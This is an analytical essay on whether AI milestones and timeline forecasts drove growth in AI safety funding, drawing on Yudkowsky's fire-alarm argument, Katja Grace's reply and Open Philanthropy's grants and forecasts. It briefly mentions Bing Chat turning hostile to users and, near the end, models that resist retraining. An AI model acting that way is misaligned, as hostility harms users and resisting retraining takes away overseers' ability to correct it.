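There is less evidence of growth after GPT-2. The largest safety grant of the period, the $55 million for CSET, came a month before GPT-2. The Long-Term Future Fund made grants more often in 2019, but it had reorganized in 2018 to do so. MIRI received a two-year grant of $7.7 million in February 2020, compared with a two-year grant of $2.1 million in February 2019. The increase was smaller than it looks, because in 2019 MIRI was also receiving $1.25 million a year from an older grant. MIRI's research at the time had little to do with language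 models, so GPT-2 is not an obvious reason for the increase.

The number of technical papers from safety organizations fell in 2020. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, found that the fall was mostly in conference papers and affected all four of the largest contributors, including OpenAI and DeepMind. Their dating method should have raised the count for 2020, because it included both new preprints and older ones that journals published that year. But they had had less time to find papers from 2020 than from earlier years.

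Most people in the debate over GPT-2 already worked on AI or AI safety, so the debate did not count as growth. GPT-2 may have contributed to growth later, because it convinced Dario Amodei of the potential of language models about two years before he helped found Anthropic. Any such growth would not have been visible by the end of 2020.

### Why a response might not appear

One explanation is that some of these systems were too narrow to change anyone's mind about AI in general. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that AI's first impressive feats tend to be those that turn out to be easier than people thought. People therefore learned more about chess from Deep Blue's victory than about progress toward general AI. He thought AlphaGo was different because its designers had applied fairly general methods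 to Go.

Narrowness is a good explanation for the lack of visible growth in AI safety after Deep Blue, and probably after AlphaFold 2. It doesn't explain the lack of growth after AlphaZero, which was more general than AlphaGo, or after the transformer, which researchers soon used for much more than translation.

Specialists may also have expected the result, because AlphaZero came from the same company as AlphaGo less than two years later. A similar disagreement arose in February 2023, when Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became hostile to its users. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* treated the chatbot's behavior as a reason to panic, but one commenter found it "scary in expected ways". Another replied that each new sign of the trend continuing should worry people more, unless they had been completely sure it would continue.

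An example supports the second commenter. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that larger models will keep improving. The next model is certain to be impressive if they do, and has a 50% chance of being impressive if progress is stalling. The researcher therefore puts the overall chance of an impressive model at 80%, but seeing one should still raise their confidence in continued progress from 60% to 75%. Expected milestones should therefore have some effect, though a smaller one than surprises.

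The transformer was introduced in 2017 as a better way to translate text, and few people could have known then that it would lead to ChatGPT. Even in hindsight, people disagree about which results were warnings. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* thought the first warning came from DeepMind in 2017, or perhaps from OpenAI in 2020, neither of which invented the transformer.

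Finally, the field may have been too small for a change to be visible. If it had 50 people and a count could be off by ten, five extra hires would be 10% growth but too few to detect. The same growth in a field of 1,000 would be 100 people.

Counts of new organizations have the same problem. From 2017 to 2020, technical organizations opened at an average rate of three every two years. If a milestone had raised the rate by half, to 4.5 every two years, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of three or fewer opening in a two-year period. The counts therefore can't rule out a moderate response to AlphaZero or the Dota and StarCraft systems.

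### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's essay, published in October 2017 between the transformer and AlphaZero, gives a social reason for the lack of response. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students alone in the room reacted 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three didn't react. Students seated with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

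In Yudkowsky's view, the students stayed because they were afraid of looking foolish, not because they were waiting for better evidence of a fire. A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He argued that AI would never have such an alarm, because people can always dispute what an advance means. Even the inventors of a technology often can't tell how close it is. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

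Yudkowsky thought that experts who called general AI distant had rarely worked out what they expected to happen before it arrived. At one conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two gave hesitant answers, one of which was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything.

He also cited a survey in which AI researchers' forecasts varied widely with the wording of the question. One group gave even odds that all occupations would be automated within 121 years. Another group, asked about machines outperforming people at every task, gave even odds of that happening within 44 years. Readers of the essay suggested a less damning explanation for part of the gap. The first group had just answered questions about several individual jobs, and may have felt that full automation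 had to come later than all of them.

Yudkowsky concluded that nothing short of a working general AI would make everyone agree it was time to act. People who planned to work on the problem later would keep putting it off, much as MIRI's would-be donors often planned to give "next year" two years in a row. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) featured his closing argument that people had to choose between acting despite their uncertainty and not acting at all. At least one reader was persuaded, commenting that they would probably stop waiting for warning signs.

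### What ChatGPT did to the argument

The response to ChatGPT, from the extinction statement to the new government institutes, was much larger than Yudkowsky's essay suggested it would be. He had predicted that any general panic would have nothing to do with how close the danger was, and might start with a Hollywood film. The concern in 2023 followed real AI systems, and several leading scientists shared it.

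ChatGPT seems to have made it easier to warn people about AI. In April 2022, before its release, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* urged leading figures in effective altruism to warn that human-level AI might be near. The author soon retracted the post as rash and apologized to readers, but stood by its estimate of how likely such AI was. A year later, some of the most respected people in AI were giving public warnings.

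Yudkowsky was right that experts would continue to disagree. Marcus (2025), in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, argued that general AI is possible but that large language models won't lead to it. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* sets a stricter test, defining a fire alarm roughly as something that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a book on aligning AI. The public statements of 2023 can't show that ChatGPT passed this test, because their signers were not a representative sample of researchers.

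ChatGPT therefore made many people feel free to act, but it did not produce general agreement that action was necessary. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because a field can grow quickly if a few thousand people feel free to join it, whatever the rest of the profession thinks.

### Gradual concern and alarms that people build

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, had challenged the argument before ChatGPT. Grace (2021) agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but doubted that they need an alarm to overcome it. Fire alarms often fail to overcome it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room despite both the smoke and a ringing fire alarm. She thought alarms mostly help by waking people up or alerting those who haven't noticed the fire, and that people also leave because someone in authority expects them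 to.

She argued that concern usually builds gradually. A few people risk looking foolish, others investigate, and each new piece of evidence makes the worry easier to defend. In 1976, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. But smaller groups of scientists had already been worried and investigating.

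Both accounts predict that most milestones won't produce a visible jump. According to Yudkowsky, people keep waiting, while according to Grace, each milestone persuades a few more people. Growth over several years should distinguish the two accounts, and it favors Grace's, because the number of technical safety organizations grew severalfold during the 2010s without any event that everyone accepted as an alarm. Her account fits the sudden changes of 2023 less well, though it doesn't exclude them.

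Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what to do when they ring. She thought a statement of concern from Stephen Hawking was more like an alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for judging the danger. The 2015 open letter and the 2023 extinction statement worked in a similar way. This would help explain why growth followed some milestones and not others, since no comparable statement accompanied AlphaZero.

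Others have proposed building alarms deliberately. Scott Aaronson, in *AI safety: what should actually be done now?*, responded to the 2023 pause letter by calling for clearly defined warning signs and agreed responses to each. Oren Etzioni had suggested watching for "canaries", advances that would show general AI was getting closer. *New article from Oren Etzioni* objects that there might be too little time between those advances and general AI to do anything useful.

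### Telling no response from a late or invisible one

Flat counts after a milestone are evidence of no response only if they would have revealed an increase large enough to matter. For Watson, AlphaZero, and the Dota and StarCraft systems, the available counts couldn't reveal even a 50% rise in new organizations, so whether the field responded to these milestones is unknown.

If the counts are good enough, the next step is to wait out the longest plausible delay and then check what reasons new founders, funders and researchers give. GPT-2 had a late effect by this standard, because Amodei named it as the model that convinced him. The transformer's effect was late and indirect, because people responded to the language models built with it.

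A milestone drew no response only if a response would have shown up in the counts, enough time has passed for it to appear, and nobody names the milestone as a reason. Deep Blue comes closest to meeting these conditions. The match made news worldwide, and even one new safety organization would have stood out because none existed, yet the first opened three years later. AlphaFold 2 is harder to judge. It is clearly absent from safety research at machine learning conferences, but biologists who became worried about it would probably have published elsewhere.

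## Forecasts as the link between AI progress and funding

There is some evidence that AlphaZero changed forecasts, though counts of new safety organizations can't show whether it changed anyone's plans. In a 2025 online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017. The participant remembered that a couple of leading safety researchers had begun to argue that human-level AI might be only five years away, and that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had also frightened people.

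Timelines are forecasts of when transformative or human-level AI will arrive. If a result in AI shortens a funder's timelines, funding may follow years later, when no recent milestone seems to explain it.

### How a forecast moves money

A surprising result leads people who forecast AI progress to raise their estimate of the chance that transformative AI will arrive soon. A funder who accepts the new forecast sees safety work as more urgent, and pays for people and institutions before the AI they are meant to work on exists. This is called anticipatory field-building.

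Whether growth in AI safety funding appears to lead or follow AI progress depends on which milestones a chart includes. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to Stuart Russell's center in Berkeley came almost four years before GPT-3, but after the ImageNet result of 2012.

Suppose a new research institute takes five years to become useful. If a funder opens it now, it will be ready in year five, and if the funder waits five years, it will be ready in year ten. Waiting does harm only if transformative AI arrives between years five and ten. If a surprising result raises the funder's forecast of that chance from 5% to 15%, the funder has three times as much reason to start now.

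A bigger surprise could have the opposite effect. If it moved most of the probability into the next five years, the institute would probably be too late even if it opened today, and the money might do more good with an existing team.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made its first AI safety grant in 2015 and published its first forecast in May 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1%.

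He also said that without the forecast, AI risk would probably still have been one of the foundation's causes, but not such a high priority.

AI progress influenced Karnofsky's forecast mainly through conversations with three friends who worked in machine learning: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He gave little weight to surveys because he thought most people answered them off the cuff. The three friends and three other young researchers tried to list the core problems that AI had yet to solve. The list didn't seem especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined guesses pointed to a chance of at least 10%. Karnofsky acknowledged that the group wasn't representative.

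Recent results mattered because they suggested that one method, deep learning, might work on a very wide range of tasks. On ImageNet, for example, the best error rate had fallen to 3.6% by 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Karnofsky also cited speech recognition, Atari games and AlphaGo, though he thought it debatable whether AlphaGo should have surprised anyone, given the money and hardware behind it. He left out Watson's *Jeopardy!* win because it had not impressed AI researchers in the same way, so a milestone could be famous with the public and still have no effect on this funder.

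The decision to enter the field had a different main cause, the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Later in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that he had known of MIRI's arguments since 2007 but had doubted them, largely because so few experts endorsed them and he assumed the experts had good counterarguments. When AI researchers criticized Bostrom's book, Karnofsky didn't find their objections compelling, and Russell agreed with the book's central concern. Karnofsky listed the Puerto Rico conference as another major influence and deep learning as a smaller one.

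During 2015, Karnofsky changed his mind about when transformative AI might arrive, in the same months that the foundation investigated and made its first grant. Shorter timelines are therefore a weak explanation for that grant, but a better one for the larger grants that followed. AI progress may still have contributed to the first grant indirectly. Bart Selman had attributed his colleagues' new interest in AI's risks to better machine perception, and that interest helped to persuade Karnofsky.

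### What the early money paid for

Berger and Oehlsen recall that when the foundation entered the field, few projects would obviously have helped, so it paid for academic research, new institutions and training. It also funded people who disagreed about what the risks were.

In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by some students connected to Stanford, who wanted to create a summer program to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS, which Berger says now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Many of the researchers MATS trained after ChatGPT's release therefore owe their places partly to a grant made three years before that release.

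### Cotra's model and her update

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the foundation's best-known forecast between about May 2019, shortly after GPT-2, and about July 2020, shortly after GPT-3. Her model estimates how much computing power is needed to train a neural network comparable to a human brain. It then estimates when someone could afford that much, using trends in the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods and how much companies are willing to spend.

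According to Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts, the median date for transformative AI was 2052 in Cotra's model, and Cotra's own median was about 2050. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, which announced the work, that the numbers were still very much in flux. But *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the work, predicted that the report would affect millions of dollars in funding.

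In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. This tripled her odds, from 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to 0.54 (0.35/0.65), so she was treating everything she had learned and thought since 2020 as three times as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2036 as if it wouldn't.

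She gave these reasons, roughly in order of importance:

- AI might not need to do every kind of scientific work to be transformative. Automating most AI research could be enough, because the resulting systems would soon do the rest.
- AI that did this research might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would make it cheaper to train.
- She gave more weight to the possibility that simply making language models much larger would work.
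- Profitable AI would attract more investment, and AI systems would speed up research themselves.
- Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some tests had beaten forecasters' expectations.
- She had underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of almost ten.

Only the fifth of these reasons is mainly about new results in AI. Cotra thought continued scaling should raise her confidence only modestly, since she had already assumed in her model that it was likely. Most of the change came from further thought about what AI would have to do. GPT-3 and early coding models may have made that easier to imagine, but Cotra described her views as changing gradually rather than in response to any one system.

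Her later view has held up better than the original median. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits the 2020 model with foreseeing the AI boom but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

### Whether grants moved with the forecasts

Karnofsky and Cotra both estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2036, which allows a rough comparison with what the foundation did at the time.

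| Year | Forecaster | Chance by 2036 | Open Philanthropy's grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% | $5.6 million to Russell's center that August, and $30 million to OpenAI the following March |
| 2020 | Cotra | About 15% | 17 grants at least partly for AI governance, up from 2 in 2019 |
| 2022 | Cotra | About 35% | AI safety giving of $73 million, falling to $46 million in 2023 |

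The first row fits the mechanism well. The second fits less well, because Karnofsky's 10% was a minimum, so Cotra's 15% may not have been an increase, yet the number of governance grants still rose. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, the source of those counts, explains that yearly spending depended on staff time and especially on which opportunities the foundation happened to find. The number of grants is also a poor measure of spending, since one of the two grants in 2019 was the $55 million for CSET.

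In the third row, giving fell even though Cotra's estimate more than doubled. She had expected her new forecast to have little effect on the budget. In theory, it was a reason to move money toward AI, but the foundation had already wanted to spend more on AI risk and lacked the staff to find and assess grants. Cotra managed the foundation's technical safety grants until 2024, so the stall can't be due to nobody in charge knowing about the shorter forecast.

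Berger, the foundation's chief executive, said in March 2025 that its spending of about $50 million on technical safety in 2024 had been "too slow". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. He also thought the foundation had been slow to recognize that AI progress was making technical research more useful.

That last reason involves a second way AI progress can affect funding, one that doesn't depend on timelines. More capable models gave researchers real examples of problems they could previously only predict, such as systems that resist retraining. A funder could respond to these examples even if transformative AI still seemed decades away. Berger reports that the foundation recognized the change in early 2025 and that its technical giving more than tripled that year, to $157 million.

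### Medians, tails and private beliefs

A median may also be the wrong number to compare with grants. In the 2025 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky alleged that the foundation's published views had determined how it spent its money. He said that it had expected AI to be more than 30 years away and had put the chance of ruin below 10%, and that people with more urgent views had little power over funding.

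Several replies disputed this. One, in the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, said that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk, because many staff thought they had more chance of making a difference in those scenarios. If so, a 15% chance of AI by 2036 could justify large grants even with a median of 2050, and a change in the median might have little effect on funding.

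The published dates may also differ from what people believed. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the foundation, who took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. In a 2017 exercise at FHI, eight people gave their median dates, and the middle of those answers was 2034, well before Cotra's 2050.

Publication dates can mislead too. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy published a report on how fast AI might take off, which makes the report look like a reaction. In a dispute over blame, someone who had worked on the model behind the report replied that its basic argument existed by December 2021 and that it was nearly final before ChatGPT came out. This is a recollection, and some of the people replying had reason to defend the foundation, but a dated draft could confirm or refute it.

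### What AI researchers expected

Researchers outside the safety field changed their forecasts later. In a 2016 survey, their median estimate put human-level AI 45 years away, in about 2061, as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a median of 2060 in a survey from late 2019. A 2022 survey again gave 2060. The next one, in 2023, gave 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

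The median forecast hardly changed between AlphaGo and GPT-3, or in the two years after GPT-3, then moved 13 years earlier in the first survey after ChatGPT. Cotra had shortened her timelines before that. People's behavior followed a similar pattern, with a few specialists responding to GPT-3 and a much wider group responding to ChatGPT.

These dates are limited evidence because forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In the 2016 survey, the two versions of the question that Yudkowsky compared in his fire alarm essay gave medians about 75 years apart, far more than the 13-year change. The surveys also reached different people. Some of the researchers from 2016 answered again in 2019, and their combined forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were more alike, so wording is a less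 likely explanation for the drop between them.

Support for safety research rose before GPT-3, while the median forecast date stayed almost the same, so shorter timelines can't explain the increase. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 47% of researchers surveyed in 2016 wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) puts the figure at 68% among those surveyed in 2019.

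Part of the rise may come from a change in how safety was defined. The 2019 questionnaire described it broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The 2016 version contrasted work on AI's capabilities with work on minimizing its risks. Some researchers might support safety work under the 2019 description but not work on minimizing AI's risks.

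Experts can also underestimate how soon AI will reach a result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's predictions of AI scores on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems change over time.

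Whose forecast a funder trusts also matters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which participants predicted when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert chose 2030. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, chose 2028. The public chose 2037, so a funder who trusted the public's forecast would have seen far less reason to hurry.

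### The reasons for hurrying in 2026

In 2026 the head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving gave shorter timelines as one of two reasons for moving faster. Many experts thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and this person's own forecast had shortened because of rapid capability progress, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and daily use of AI. Revenue and daily use have no single date, so any list of milestones would omit some of the reasons the forecast changed.

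The second reason was that the foundation forecast a wave of new donations and wanted organizations to be ready for it. Since organizations need time to hire and plan, a dollar now would be worth more than a dollar in two years. This is a reason to build the field before the donors arrive, and it would hold even if AI timelines had not changed. The grantmaker also thought most of the foundation's AI work was worth doing under long timelines.

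Both reasons predated that summer. In his March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow. He also expected the AI boom to produce a surge of philanthropy, but warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers had limited time and might spend it starting organizations that would grow later.

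Instead, the foundation's AI safety commitments were soon on track to nearly triple. Short timelines and expected donations can't fully explain this, since Berger knew about both in March. By the later announcement, however, the foundation had shortened its investigations, and most grants needed approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Faster decisions probably let it act on urgency it already felt. Further AI progress and that summer's incidents may have added to that urgency.

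### Reasons given afterwards

Funders may overstate the role of forecasts when they look back on their decisions. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (September 2026), Berger said the foundation's early AI bets "look quite prescient". A funder that has been proved right has an incentive to attribute its bets to a forecast, even if other motives mattered more.

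In 2016 Karnofsky put the reception of a book first and deep learning much lower. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen introduced the early work with the 2016 forecast, which they based partly on the pace of AI progress. What both accounts say is accurate, but the later one makes AI progress seem more central to the decision than it was.

Karnofsky published the forecast six years before ChatGPT, so hindsight can't have produced it. The reasons given in 2026 also have some support from earlier writing, since Berger's letter described the same shift in expectations five months before the record commitments of August. His admissions that the foundation spent too slowly and that he misjudged AI progress are more believable than praise for its foresight would be. But they aren't entirely against his interests, because a funder that says it is catching up has a good argument for giving more.

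### Growth in the funder's wealth

The foundation's giving might have grown without any change in forecasts. The founders of Good Ventures, its main funder, want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, so their giving had to rise at some point regardless of what happened in AI. In March 2025 Berger reported that their giving was approaching the level this plan required.

Spending beyond that level was a separate decision. Because timelines seemed to have shortened, Berger asked whether the foundation should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster, which he called an open question. A year later he described Good Ventures as eager to accelerate its spending. This order of events suggests that forecasts influenced the extra spending, but the AI boom may also have made the founders richer in the meantime.

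During an AI boom, wealth and forecasts usually both favor more giving, but they diverged around 2022. Cotra's timelines shortened while the foundation's assets lost half their value and FTX collapsed, and AI safety giving then fell. The loss of wealth could explain that fall, but a lack of staff may also have contributed. Cotra had written before FTX's collapse that staff, not money, limited the foundation's work on AI risk, and the shortage of grantmakers lasted into 2024. Shorter timelines seem to have increased giving only when the foundation also had enough staff to make grants.
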